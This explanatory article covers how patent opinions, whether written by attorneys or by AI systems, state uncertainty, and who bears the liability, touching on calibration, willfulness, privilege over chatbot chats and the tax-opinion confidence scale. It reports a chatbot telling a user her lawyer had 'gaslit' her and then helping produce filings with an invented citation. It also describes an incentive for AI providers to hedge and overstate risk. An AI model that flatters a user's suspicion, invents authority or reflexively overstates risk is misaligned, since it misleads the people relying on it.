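# How AI systems should express uncertainty in legal opinions that clients act on

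## What a patent opinion says and what a client does with it

A patent opinion is a written legal assessment of whether a product or process infringes a patent, or whether the patent would survive a challenge. Companies commission these opinions before launching a product, signing a license or settling a dispute. Patent attorneys have traditionally written them, but AI systems now produce such assessments too, some as drafts for an attorney and some as answers that go straight to an engineer or manager. The conclusion is usually a forecast of what a court or patent office would decide, and the client spends money based on it, so it matters how sure the author was and whether that confidence was justified.

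### Claims, elements and equivalents

A patent's claims are the numbered sentences that define what its owner can stop others from doing. Each claim is made up of elements. For example, claim 10 of the patent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cuozzo Speed Technologies, LLC v. Michelle K. Lee* (2016) has three: a GPS receiver; a controller that uses the receiver's signals to keep updating a colored display, which shows the driver which speeds are over the limit on that road; and a speedometer "integrally attached" to the display.

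A product infringes a claim only if it meets every element. The World Intellectual Property Organization's guide *Identifying Inventions in the Public Domain* (2020) illustrates the rule with a claim to a table comprising a flat surface, four legs and a drawer. A client's table has the surface, the legs and a footrest, but no drawer, so the claim does not appear to cover it. The footrest is irrelevant because "comprising" leaves the claim open to products with additional features. Attorneys lay this comparison out in a claim chart, with a row for each element and columns for the element's meaning, the relevant part of the product, and whether that part meets the element.

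Few real disputes are as clear-cut as the missing drawer. Under the doctrine of equivalents, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Warner-Jenkinson Company, Inc. v. Hilton Davis Chemical Co* (1997) describes it, a product outside the literal words of a claim may still infringe if its elements are equivalent to the claimed ones. Courts apply the doctrine element by element, commonly testing whether the substitute performs substantially the same function, in substantially the same way, with the same result. Patent owners may be unable to use the doctrine to recover claim scope they gave up to get the patent granted. WIPO's guide compares a fertilizer claim requiring 30 to 40% of a phosphorus-containing component with a client's product containing 29%, and the entry in its chart is "Cannot determine".

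Before comparing a patent claim with a product, a lawyer has to decide what the claim's words mean, a step called claim construction. US courts give a term the ordinary meaning it would have to a person skilled in the field, and they look for that meaning in the claim itself, the patent's description and the record of the owner's exchanges with the patent office. Suppose a carmaker replaces the dial with a single screen that shows both the speed reading and the red zone. Reasonable lawyers could disagree about whether this is a speedometer "integrally attached" to a colored display, since both are pixels on one panel. If the other two elements are plainly present, infringement depends on what "integrally attached" means.

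### Validity, and who has to prove what

A company that meets every element of a claim can still escape liability if the claim is invalid. The usual challenge relies on prior art, meaning earlier patents, publications and products. A claim lacks novelty if a single piece of prior art discloses all its elements together. It is obvious if a person of ordinary skill in the field would have arrived at it from what already existed, often by combining several sources. Garmin challenged the speedometer patent as obvious. One earlier patent described using GPS to find the local speed limit, another described a colored plate that marked the limit, and a third described a rotatable pointer that did the same. The Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal inside the US patent office, concluded that anyone with ordinary skill and creativity could have combined them, and canceled claim 10 and two others.

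Claim construction affects both infringement and validity. A broad reading of a term covers more products, which hurts the accused company, but it also covers more prior art, which helps it. An opinion cannot consistently rely on a narrow reading to avoid infringement and a broad reading of the same term to invalidate the patent.

Clients also tend to confuse the right to a patent with the right to sell. *Freedom-to-Operate (FTO) Assessment*, a set of European Patent Office slides by Soltmann, gives the example of a competitor who holds a patent on a telephone with a case and an extensible antenna. If you add a self-focusing camera lens, you may well get a patent on the combination, but you cannot sell it, because your telephone still has the case and the antenna. Your competitor cannot sell the improved version either.

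The burden of proof depends on the question and the forum. A patent owner must prove infringement by a preponderance of the evidence, which the jury instructions in *Abaxis, Inc. v. Cepheid* define as "more probably true than not true". In court, a challenger must prove invalidity by clear and convincing evidence. In a dispute between Illumina and CGI, the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware explained this to jurors as proof that the fact is "highly probable". The Supreme Court confirmed the higher standard in 2011 in *Microsoft v. i4i Limited Partnership*, which SCOTUSblog summarizes. Under that ruling, a judge may tell the jury that evidence the patent examiner never considered can carry greater weight, according to Faegre Baker Daniels' *Supreme Court Decides Microsoft Corp. v. i4i Ltd. Partnership*. Before the Board, the U.S. Code requires a challenger to prove invalidity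 only by a preponderance of the evidence.

The same prior art can therefore fail to invalidate a patent in court but succeed at the Board. The U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged this in *Cuozzo* and treated the inconsistency as part of Congress's design. An opinion that a patent is "probably invalid" is thus incomplete unless it names the forum.

Readers can also easily mistake a burden of proof for a forecast. "Highly probable" describes how convinced jurors must be before they find a claim invalid, not the chance that they will. An attorney who is 90% sure that a jury will find the prior art suggestive, but not strong enough to make invalidity highly probable, is giving the invalidity defense about a 10% chance of success, even if the attorney thinks the patent should never have issued.

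### The three common opinions

A non-infringement opinion compares a known patent with a known product. For every claim that the owner might assert, it must identify at least one element that the product lacks, both literally and by equivalents. Dependent claims reduce the work. Claim 14 of the speedometer patent, for example, is the indicator of claim 10 with a colored filter as the display, so a product that does not infringe claim 10 does not infringe claim 14 either. An invalidity opinion is logically harder to support, because the prior art must account for every element of the claim. *Written Opinions Of Counsel* (Gerety, 2017) notes that an opinion on either question must be reasonable but need not be unequivocal.

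To write a freedom-to-operate opinion, the author starts with the client's product, searches for patents in force in each country where the client plans to make or sell it, and analyzes those that look risky. ACC Docket's *Freedom to Operate Opinions*, written for in-house lawyers, defines this as assessing how likely someone is to sue and how likely the company is to win if they do. The two likelihoods can differ, so a company may worry more about a doubtful patent whose owner often sues than about a strong one whose owner licenses readily.

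No rule dictates the structure of a patent opinion, but good ones are organized similarly. They begin with the facts and assumptions, including what the product is, which countries are covered, and which patents or features are under review. Next come the law and its tests, claim construction, the element-by-element comparison, and a conclusion for each claim. A freedom-to-operate report should also describe the search, and WIPO recommends that it list the databases, search terms, time limits, and anything the searcher deliberately left out. Clients tend to give the opening facts too little attention. If the engineers change the design after the attorney signs, the conclusion still applies only to the old design.

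WIPO's guide has four categories for conclusions. A claim "could be interpreted" to cover the product if most experts would probably read it that way, and "may be interpreted" to cover it if that reading is merely rational. The other two are "does not appear to cover" and "no determination can be made". The guide is for people doing informal analysis without a legal license, so it forbids them to write "infringe" and describes their results as informed guesses about a hypothetical lawsuit. An attorney's opinion can draw legal conclusions, but it is still a forecast of that lawsuit.

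Freedom-to-operate work is also limited by its search, because nobody can analyze a patent the search did not find. Keyword searches miss documents that use other words for the same feature, and databases are not always up to date. Even a flawless search on launch day leaves a gap, because patent applications generally stay unpublished for their first 18 months and applicants can amend their claims afterwards.

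### What the client decides

A company with a favorable opinion usually launches and accepts the remaining risk. If the patent owner later complains, the company can use the opinion's arguments to get the complaint withdrawn or negotiate a lower royalty. A competent opinion may also help defend against enhanced damages for willful infringement.

After an unfavorable opinion, the company has more options. It can redesign the product to drop a claimed element, which may be cheap or may require a research project, and the new design may need a fresh search. It can pay for a license to remove the uncertainty. It can challenge the patent, preferably with prior art found during the search, or buy it. It can also wait for the patent to expire, leave one country out of the launch, or go ahead anyway.

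These decisions do not all need the same degree of assurance. A 70% chance of non-infringement may be enough for a software feature that the company can switch off in an afternoon, but it is a poor basis for building a factory. An opinion that gives only "low risk", or a number the client cannot interpret, does not give the client the information needed to tell these cases apart.

### Outcome probability and analysis confidence

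An opinion can be uncertain in two ways. Outcome probability is the chance that a court or patent office would decide the question a given way. Analysis confidence is how far a client can trust the analysis, given the facts, documents and law that its author had.

Suppose a system has the patent, its full history at the patent office, and complete engineering drawings. Infringement depends on the term "integrally attached", and the arguments on each side are about equally good. The system puts the chance of non-infringement at 55%. The analysis is sound, but the question is close, and another month of work might not change the estimate. Now suppose a different system searches a single database with a handful of keywords and reports a 95% chance that a product is free of other people's patents. This estimate deserves far less trust than the first, even though it is more favorable. If there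 is a one-in-five chance that the search missed a patent that would block the product, the true figure is nearer 76% (0.95 × 0.8).

A system should include known gaps, such as the chance of a missed patent, in its probability where it can. A second measure is still useful because the client needs to know where the uncertainty comes from. Two products might both come out at 55%, one because judges could read a term either way and the other because nobody has seen the source code. The first client should consider a redesign or a license, while the second should get the code.

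Intelligence analysts have used this distinction for years. *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets for US intelligence agencies, separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for the judgment. It also prohibits putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because combining them can confuse readers. The National Intelligence University reports that questions from senior readers revealed this confusion.

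In *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory*, Koomullil (2026) points out that an AI tool's "87% confidence" score reflects the data the model learned from, not truth. The paper proposes having a language model score how well each claim element matches a product, then using proof-checking software to verify the calculations based on those scores. Koomullil compares this to a verified calculator, which does the arithmetic correctly but leaves the user responsible for the inputs. A 95% result calculated from bad match scores would therefore still pass the check.

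### Calibration, discrimination and abstention

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match results. If a system assigns 80% probability to 50 conclusions and about 40 prove right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 30 do, it is overconfident, and clients who relied on the 80% figure were using conclusions that were right only 60% of the time.

Discrimination is the ability of a confidence score to separate right answers from wrong ones. A system that gives every answer 70% confidence, and is right 70% of the time, is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Its client knows that about three answers in ten are wrong but not which ones to send to an attorney. A system can also have perfect discrimination and poor calibration. If it gives all its right answers 99% and all its wrong answers 90%, the scores separate the two groups but greatly overstate the chance that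 the second group is correct.

Abstention means declining to give a conclusion, wholly or on one issue, and saying why. Suppose a patent claim requires a device to encrypt data before storing it, and the client has supplied only a marketing brochure. A sensible system analyzes the other elements, declines to reach a conclusion on encryption, and names the document that would settle it. If the brochure's appendix had described the encryption step, the same refusal would be a false abstention. Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers, 80% if it answers 80 out of 100. A system can raise its accuracy by refusing every difficult question, but its client still has to decide whether to launch. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

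### Where AI systems come in

In the most conventional arrangement, an AI system drafts the claim charts or the opinion, and a patent attorney checks, corrects and signs it. Companies also use AI in-house to decide which questions to take to an attorney. *FTO Triage*, a prompt from Agnostic Skills for Legal that anyone can paste into a chatbot, is a small example. It limits each chat to one product or feature and tells the model to state at the top, without softening, that the result is not a freedom-to-operate opinion.

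An engineer can also ask a chatbot, and the question need not be about patents. Gregory Kline, an intellectual property lawyer at Thermo Fisher Scientific, describes such a case in Bloomberg Government's *Invisible AI Patent Risks Your Legal Team Is Probably Missing* (2026). An employee preparing a user manual gets a laboratory method from a language model. The answer has no author, citation or patent number that might raise suspicion. The research team considers the method routine, so patent counsel never sees it, and the patent owner sends a letter six months after the product ships.

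## Who pays when an opinion is wrong or overconfident

The company that receives the patent owner's letter pays first for a wrong opinion and usually pays the most. Patent infringement requires no bad intent, so a company that honestly relied on a mistaken opinion owes the same basic damages as one that never sought one. Under section 284 of the Patent Act, those damages are at least a reasonable royalty. A court may also order the company to stop selling the infringing product. A good opinion mainly protects the company from a penalty on top of those damages. The attorney who signed the opinion generally pays only if the client can prove negligence. Whether the supplier of an AI system has to pay is mostly unsettled.

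### Triple damages and the client's state of mind

Section 284 lets a judge raise damages to as much as three times the original amount. LaFuze, Rodgers and Valek observe in *Exculpatory Patent Opinions and Special Problems Regarding Waiver of Privilege* that a patent owner who alleges infringement inevitably alleges willful infringement too. In one case, a jury awarded the medical device maker Stryker $70 million in lost profits from its competitor Zimmer. The trial judge added $6.1 million and tripled the total to more than $228 million, after testimony that Zimmer had all but told its designers to copy Stryker's products.

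The Supreme Court reviewed that award in *Halo Electronics v. Pulse Electronics* (2016). The appeals court had thrown out the tripling because Zimmer's lawyers raised reasonable defenses at trial, whether or not anyone at the company had those defenses in mind when it sold the product. The Supreme Court rejected that test and told judges to look at what the infringer knew when it acted. It also lowered the patent owner's burden of proof from clear and convincing evidence to a preponderance, and reserved enhanced damages for egregious cases.

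The other dispute in *Halo* resembles what now happens with chatbots. Halo wrote to Pulse in 2002 offering to license its patents. A Pulse engineer concluded that the patents were invalid, and Pulse kept selling. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts without deciding whether the engineer's view was good enough. After *Halo*, though, a company needs evidence of what it believed at the time of the sales, and an opinion bought after the lawsuit starts is weak evidence of that.

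Chief Judge Nies (1992), in *Read Corp. v. Portec, Inc*, set out the factors that judges still use to decide whether to increase damages and by how much. Klarquist's *Enhancement of Damages* lists nine:

- deliberate copying
- whether the infringer, once it knew of the patent, investigated its scope and formed a good-faith belief that it was invalid or not infringed
- the infringer's behavior in the litigation
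- its size and financial condition
- the closeness of the case
- how long the misconduct lasted
- any remedial action
- any motivation to harm the patent owner
- any attempt to conceal the misconduct

An opinion matters most to the second factor. A company with a careful opinion can still lose on the others, for example if it copied the product and hid the copying.

A company does not have to get an opinion, though in effect it once did. Sughrue's *Continued Relevance of Halo v. Pulse* recounts that the appeals court used to expect a potential infringer to consult counsel before starting. If the company later produced no opinion, the court could infer that it had either not consulted counsel or received an unfavorable opinion. The court reconsidered this inference in *Knorr-Bremse* (2004) because it was damaging attorney-client privilege. Congress then enacted section 298, which bars a patent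 owner from using the absence of counsel's advice to prove willfulness or an intent to induce infringement. According to the Federalist Society's summary of *Halo*, Justice Breyer likewise thought, in a concurrence, that a failure to consult counsel should not count against the infringer.

Section 298 covers only missing advice, so it does not exclude a chatbot's saved answer. If an engineer asks a chatbot about a patent and the chatbot puts the chance of infringement at 80%, the patent owner can argue that the saved answer is evidence of what the company knew.

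The client's protection also depends on whether the opinion concerns infringement or validity. A company that sells equipment and teaches customers to use it in a patented way may be liable for inducing their infringement, but only if it knew that their acts infringed, so an honest belief that they did not is a defense. In *Commil v. Cisco* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an honest belief that the patent is invalid is not a defense. The majority reasoned that infringement and validity are separate questions, that the law presumes patents valid, and that a company with doubts can challenge the patent directly. Justice Scalia argued in dissent that nobody can infringe an invalid patent, so anyone who believes a patent is invalid also believes there is no infringement to induce. In 2014, before the ruling, the law firm Finnegan had recommended both kinds of opinion as a defense to inducement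 claims.

An AI system that reports only a "10% risk" doesn't show whether the risk is low because the patent is probably invalid or because the product probably doesn't infringe it. If the estimate rests mainly on strong prior art and a court upholds the patent anyway, the company's belief that the patent was invalid is no defense to a claim of inducing infringement, although it may still help the company avoid enhanced damages. A client that could be sued for inducing its customers to infringe therefore needs separate estimates for invalidity and noninfringement.

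### What makes an opinion competent

Courts give little weight to an opinion that a careful company would not have relied on. In the usual wording, from *Ortho Pharmaceutical v. Smith* (1992), counsel's opinion must be thorough enough, combined with other factors, to make the infringer believe that "a court might reasonably hold" the patent invalid, not infringed or unenforceable. *Noninfringement Opinions* (2004), an article in the Michigan Bar Journal, repeats this standard.

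Under *Ortho*, the test is whether a court might reasonably hold what the opinion concludes. This is a low bar when read as a forecast. An attorney can meet it by giving the non-infringement argument a 35% chance and explaining the claim construction under which a judge would accept it. An opinion can therefore have some value against a willfulness charge without predicting a win. But *Ortho* is older than *Halo*, and its test sets no percentage. A company that launches with a 35% chance of winning is in a weaker position than one with a 70% chance, because the patent owner can argue that the company expected to lose.

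The bar for thoroughness is higher. Crowell & Moring's *Competence Of Proffered Counsel Opinions Is Relevant To Willful Infringement* (2006) describes *Golden Blount v. Peterson*, in which the accused company relied on oral advice from its lawyer, who had examined neither the patent's history at the patent office nor the accused product. The courts did not let the company use that advice to avoid a finding of willfulness. The Michigan article adds that judges look for an adequate factual foundation and discount opinions that are conclusory on their face. Stating high confidence, such as 95%, does not make up for either defect.

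No US court appears to have decided whether an AI system's output, without an attorney's involvement, can show good faith. The output is not advice of counsel, but it could still help show good faith. The *Read* factor concerns whether the infringer investigated and formed an honest belief, and the investigator need not be a lawyer. Justice Breyer wrote in *Halo* that an engineer or the owner of a small firm might reasonably conclude, without being reckless, that a product does not infringe. An engineer who gives an AI system the patent, its prosecution history and the product drawings, and then checks the resulting element-by-element comparison, has done more than the lawyer in *Golden Blount*.

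A patent owner would have good arguments against a company that relied on a chatbot's opinion. Many chatbots tell users to consult an attorney, so a company that relied on the answer alone ignored that warning. Nobody can cross-examine the model about why it read a term narrowly. The chat may also show that an engineer asked the question five times, describing the product more favorably each time, until the answer changed. A judge will probably treat AI output as one piece of evidence about the company's investigation, and its weight will depend on what the system reviewed and who checked it. A figure such as "92% confidence" without supporting reasoning is close to the conclusory opinions that courts already disregard.

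### When the patent owner can read the chat

Attorney-client privilege normally protects confidential communications between a client and a patent attorney for the purpose of legal advice. The work product doctrine separately protects material that someone prepares because of actual or expected litigation. In February 2026, two federal judges reached opposite results on whether conversations with a chatbot are protected.

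Bradley Heppner, an executive whom prosecutors accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on his possible defense when he knew he was a target. Federal agents later seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Rakoff held that the documents were not privileged because Claude is not an attorney, Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to third parties, and Heppner had not used Claude to get legal advice, which Claude disclaims giving. They were not work product either, because Heppner had acted on his own and not at his lawyers' direction.

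In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), a woman was suing her former employer without a lawyer in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, and the employer demanded everything about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. Magistrate Judge Patti rejected the demand as irrelevant or disproportionate and said the work product doctrine would protect the material anyway. He wrote that ChatGPT and similar programs are "tools, not persons", and a party loses work product protection only by disclosing material to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one.

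*Warner* and *Heppner* conflict less directly than they first appear to. Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes* points out that the court in *Warner* applied a civil rule that expressly covers documents prepared by a party, which did not apply in *Heppner*, a criminal case. Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* counts at least eight decisions on AI chats in about four months. Several civil courts declined to follow *Heppner*, mostly in cases where people represented themselves. One of them, in *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, protected most of a company representative's ChatGPT conversations under Texas's broad rule. All eight decisions came from trial-level judges, and none binds another court.

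Even the more protective rulings may not help a company that checks a product before launch. They concern work product protection, which requires litigation or the expectation of it, and an engineer doing a routine freedom-to-operate check usually doesn't expect a lawsuit. Attorney-client privilege would protect the same exchange with a patent attorney even without a lawsuit, but a chatbot is not an attorney. The engineer's chat could therefore fall outside both protections. A company that has already received a threatening letter has a better work product argument.

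The patent law blog IPKat (2026) connects *Heppner* to triple damages and warns that any written opinion on infringement or validity is risky without a clear attorney-client relationship, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Suppose an engineer's AI chat in March puts the chance that a product infringes at 80%. In May, a patent attorney reads the prosecution history, finds that the patent owner gave up the broad reading of the key term, and puts the chance at 25%. The company launches the product in June and loses at trial two years later, with basic damages of $10 million. The patent owner shows the jury the March chat as proof that the company knew it was probably infringing, and asks for triple damages of $30 million.

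The company would answer that the chatbot was wrong and that it relied on its attorney. To prove that reliance, it has to produce the attorney's opinion and give up privilege over it. JD Supra's *Privilege Preserved* describes how a court made this distinction in a copyright case against OpenAI. A defendant may deny willfulness and keep its legal advice secret, but it can lose the privilege if it uses that advice to show good faith. The patent owner may then also ask for the drafts. Baker Donelson's *Privilege, Discovery, and Litigation Risks in Enforcing AI-Drafted Patents* warns that parties in patent cases may request prompts, outputs and the exchanges between them in discovery.

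Overstating the risk can thus create legal exposure even when the client never acts on the figure. Having counsel direct the analysis is a better solution than making the system play down bad news, which would lead the client to launch products it should have redesigned. Rakoff remarked that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have functioned like a professional acting as the lawyers' agent, and privilege can cover such an agent's work, but he did not have to decide the point. Baker Donelson also recommends closed or enterprise tools whose contracts prohibit training on inputs or disclosing them.

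Clients can also lose privilege they already have. Heppner's counsel said that some of what Heppner typed into Claude came from his lawyers. Rakoff held that even if that information had been privileged, Heppner waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. By that reasoning, a manager who pastes an attorney's confidential opinion into a public chatbot to get a summary could expose the opinion to disclosure.

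### The attorney who signs

A client who loses money on a wrong opinion may sue the attorney for malpractice. The client generally has to show that the attorney fell short of ordinary professional care and that this caused the loss, for example because careful advice would have led the client to redesign a product. Because a wrong forecast alone is not enough, an attorney who carefully reached a 70% estimate has a strong defense if the less likely outcome occurs.

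Overconfident legal advice can be negligent even when the analysis behind it is correct. Suppose a patent's prosecution history supports two readings of a claim term, and competent attorneys would put the chance of non-infringement between 50% and 65%. An attorney analyzes every element correctly but writes "we see no material risk." The client would have bought a license if told the chance was 60%, but takes the opinion to mean something like 99% and doesn't buy one. The attorney would respond that patent litigation is unpredictable and that the client, a sophisticated business, knew it. If the opinion had stated a probability and the reasons for it, this dispute would be easier for both sides to resolve.

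A lawyer who uses AI remains responsible for the opinion. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies the existing ethics rules to generative AI. Lawyers must understand what a tool can and cannot do, and how much they must check its output depends on the tool and the task. They need the client's informed consent before they enter confidential information into a tool that learns from its inputs. They must also tell the client about the AI when its output will influence a significant decision, such as when they use it to evaluate the likely outcome of litigation, which an infringement opinion usually does.

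The ABA's opinion is guidance, and the states make the binding rules. Proposals in California and Texas in 2026 address lawyers' duty to verify AI output more directly. Supporters of explicit rules can point to the lawyers who keep filing invented citations. The main argument against such rules is that the duty of competence already requires lawyers to check work before signing it, whoever drafted it, and that a rule about one technology will soon be outdated.

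An opinion is also harder to verify than a court filing. An attorney can check in minutes whether a cited case exists, and can compare a claim chart with the patent row by row, but has no document against which to check an estimated 85% chance of non-infringement. To adopt that number responsibly, the attorney needs either an independent estimate or records of how often the system's past 85% conclusions proved right.

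### The company that supplies the system

Every US state restricts the practice of law to licensed people. An AI system that tells a company "your product does not infringe claim 10" is applying law to a particular client's facts, which is close to the core of what those rules reserve for lawyers. Providers reply that they supply software and the user decides what to do with it. Their argument is strongest when a patent attorney reviews the output before any client sees it.

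*Nippon Life v. OpenAI* is testing these arguments in federal court in Illinois. The insurer sued in March 2026, and the case was still pending on October 9. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) sets out the allegations. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim and later asked her attorney about reopening it. He told her that the release she had signed ruled this out. She uploaded the correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and ChatGPT said he had. She then fired her lawyers and used the chatbot to produce more than 60 filings, which included an invented citation. Nippon seeks $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

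In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argues that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practice law, and that ChatGPT predicts text and cannot have the knowledge or intent that some of the claims require. Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) reports that OpenAI's central point is that people who misuse the chatbot are responsible for what they file. Nippon answers that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a manufacturer is responsible for its product. It also cites an OpenAI report on a hacking incident that described the company's agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal. Kalish thinks OpenAI is trying to have it both ways by praising ChatGPT as a tool for people without lawyers while denying that it can give legal advice. The two positions are easier to reconcile than Kalish suggests, because a book of legal forms also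 helps people without lawyers and has no intentions.

The ruling may settle less than its publicity suggests. Illinois has a 1917 statute that bars corporations from providing legal services, which Kalish considers the obvious fit, but Nippon sued under an older law written for unlicensed individuals. The National Law Review notes that the court can decide Nippon's abuse-of-process claim without deciding whether a chatbot can practice law. Nippon was also the opponent of Dela Torre, who relied on the advice. The Illinois Supreme Court wrote in 1841 that the licensing law protects the person being represented from the mistakes of "pretenders". A manufacturer that launched a product because a chatbot wrongly cleared it would fit that purpose better than Nippon.

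Such a manufacturer could also sue for negligent misrepresentation. In many states, a business that carelessly supplies false information to guide others in their transactions is liable for the financial loss of those who justifiably rely on it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small Canadian case, a British Columbia tribunal held the airline liable on this basis and ordered it to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the correct rule was elsewhere on its site, but the tribunal saw no reason why the passenger should have known to check one page against another. A patent client would have a harder case, because an infringement conclusion is a forecast of what a court will decide, whereas Air Canada's chatbot misstated a rule that the airline controlled.

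Most providers would point to their disclaimers. A notice that the output is not legal advice makes it harder for a user to claim justified reliance, and contracts often cap the provider's liability. Users can respond that a disclaimer in the terms of service should not outweigh an advertisement for attorney-quality opinions or an answer given with 97.3% confidence. The same notice can hurt the user in a dispute with someone else. Claude's statement that it could not give formal legal advice helped defeat Heppner's claim of privilege, and a patent owner could use similar wording to argue that a company could not reasonably rely on a favorable answer.

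Disclaimers offer less protection against regulators. The US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against DoNotPay, which had sold a subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The agency alleged that the company had never tested whether its output matched the work of a human lawyer. An FTC order finalized in February 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers, and barred it from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer without evidence. The company settled without admitting liability and said the complaint concerned a few hundred customers of services it had discontinued. A provider of patent opinions likewise needs test results to support any accuracy or confidence claim it advertises.

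### Why overstating the risk also costs money

Clients also lose money when advice overstates a risk, but the lawsuits above mostly follow from advice that understated one. As an example of understatement, suppose a product would cost its maker $15 million in damages if a court found infringement, and a $2 million redesign would remove the risk. If the true chance of liability is 40%, the expected damages are $6 million, so the company should redesign. An opinion that puts the chance at 5% makes the expected damages look like $750,000, so the company launches without changes. On average, the mistake costs it $4 million, before legal fees and any enhanced damages.

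With the figures reversed, the true chance is 5% and the opinion says 40%, so the company spends $2 million to avoid an expected loss of $750,000. It is $1.25 million worse off, and it would lose more if it canceled a profitable product or bought a license it did not need.

Clients are more likely to discover that a legal opinion was too reassuring than that it was too cautious. A company that launches a product on a falsely reassuring opinion may end up in court, where its lawyers will look for someone to blame. A company that redesigns its product unnecessarily will probably never learn that the original was safe, so it has no reason to sue. Attorneys and AI providers who think only about their own liability therefore have an incentive to exaggerate risk and hedge every conclusion, and clients pay for the unnecessary changes that result.

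## How attorneys state their confidence, and how accurate it is

Attorneys rarely give a client a percentage. They show how sure they are through the verb in the conclusion, the reasoning they give for it, and the assumptions and limits they state. Tax lawyers have turned some of these habits into a scale with rough percentages, but patent attorneys have no agreed scale. The few studies that compare lawyers' forecasts with results suggest that litigators are overconfident, especially when they feel most sure.

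### Verbs, reasons, assumptions and limits

An attorney's confidence is easiest to see in the verb. An attorney may write, in decreasing order of confidence, that a court "will" or "would" rule for the client, that it "should", or that it "more likely than not" would.

Lawyers who work on financings also signal doubt by explaining their reasoning. A routine opinion, such as one that a company validly signed a contract, gives only a conclusion. A "reasoned opinion" adds the analysis, which signals that the question is difficult and that the recipient should have its own lawyers check the argument. The Association of the Bar of the City of New York's *Special Report on the Preparation of Substantive Consolidation Opinions* (2009) describes this convention for opinions on whether a bankruptcy court would pool one company's assets with those of an affiliate. Lawyers always give reasons in these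 opinions because the answer is always somewhat uncertain.

Patent practice doesn't follow this convention. Courts discount conclusory opinions, so even a very confident patent attorney writes out the analysis. Twenty pages of reasoning might worry a banker, but a manufacturer can't tell from their presence how close the question is.

An opinion's stated assumptions can matter more than the verb that expresses the attorney's confidence. Suppose a carmaker tells its attorney that its colored speed display updates only when the driver starts the engine. Claim 10 of the speedometer patent requires a controller that keeps updating the display, so the attorney puts the chance of non-infringement at 90% on that assumption. If there is a 25% chance that the engineers will switch to continuous updating before launch, which would make the product infringe, the real chance of non-infringement is about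 68% (0.75 × 0.9). A manager who reads only the 90% will overestimate the company's position, even though the attorney's conclusion is sound.

The Association of the Bar of the City of New York notes that lawyers may rely on facts in an officer's certificate without taking responsibility for them, unless they know the facts are untrue or relying on them is otherwise unreasonable.

Attorneys also limit what an opinion covers. A patent opinion might address only US law, two named patents, and the product in the attached drawings, and exclude design patents and trade secrets. It normally applies the law as of its date, and the attorney usually doesn't promise to update it. A reliance clause identifies who may rely on the opinion, often only the client, in which case an investor who receives a copy needs separate advice.

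### The tax scale

US tax lawyers have the most developed vocabulary for stating confidence. *Tax Opinion Practice* (Rothman, 2011) describes seven levels and attaches percentages to six of them. *Reasonable Basis, Underdog of Tax Opinions* (Wood, 2022) gives a similar list with some different figures.

| Level | Where it comes from | Rothman | Wood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will | Custom | 90–95% or more | 90% or more |
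| Should | Custom | 70–75% | 60% or more |
| More likely than not | Penalty and accounting rules | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| Substantial authority | Penalty rules | 35–40% | About 40% |
| Realistic possibility of success | A 1985 ABA ethics opinion | About 33% | Not listed |
| Reasonable basis | Penalty rules | 20–30% | 20% or 25% |
| Not frivolous | Rules of court and professional conduct | No figure | 10–20% |

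Three of these levels help determine whether a taxpayer who loses also pays a penalty. Outside tax shelters, a taxpayer with substantial authority can avoid the penalty for a substantial understatement of tax. One with only a reasonable basis can avoid it by disclosing the position on the return. To avoid a penalty on some tax shelters and other transactions that must be reported to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the taxpayer must reasonably believe that the position is more likely than not correct. "Will" and "should" have no such legal effect. Tax lawyers developed them by custom, and the expected level often depends on the type of deal.

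Attorneys disagree about the probability that a "should" opinion conveys, and the difference is large enough to affect decisions. Rothman calls "should" one of the least well-defined levels and complains that it sounds like a view of what the law ought to be, when the client wants a prediction. If $10 million depends on the outcome, the expected loss is $4 million at a 60% chance of winning and $2.5 million at 75%. A client who gets a "should" opinion from each of two firms may not know that the firms mean different probabilities.

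Tax practitioners and officials assign different percentages to "reasonable basis," even though a regulation defines the term. Wood recounts putting it at one in three in 2019 and then hearing from another tax lawyer that this was too high. The American Institute of CPAs had settled on 20%, and officials from the IRS office that oversees tax practitioners used 25% in a 2021 presentation. Wood accepted that the figure was lower, but two years later, in *How Tax Opinions Help Solidify Tax Positions And Prevent Penalties* (2024), again told general readers that it was roughly one in three.

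None of these figures comes from counting wins and losses. Rothman presents the percentages as a guess at the average answer experienced tax lawyers would give if forced to. Checking them would require firms to keep their old opinions and match them with results. *Tax Opinion Procedures and Policies* (Hall and Cummings, 2022) presents a survey of fellows of the American College of Tax Counsel in which only 26 of 75 said their firms had a policy on cataloging and retaining tax opinions.

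The scale also measures two different things. "More likely than not" is a forecast that the position will win, while "substantial authority" describes how much legal support the position has compared with the other side. Under the regulations, two opposing positions can both have substantial authority, so a lawyer can truthfully say that a client has it and will probably lose.

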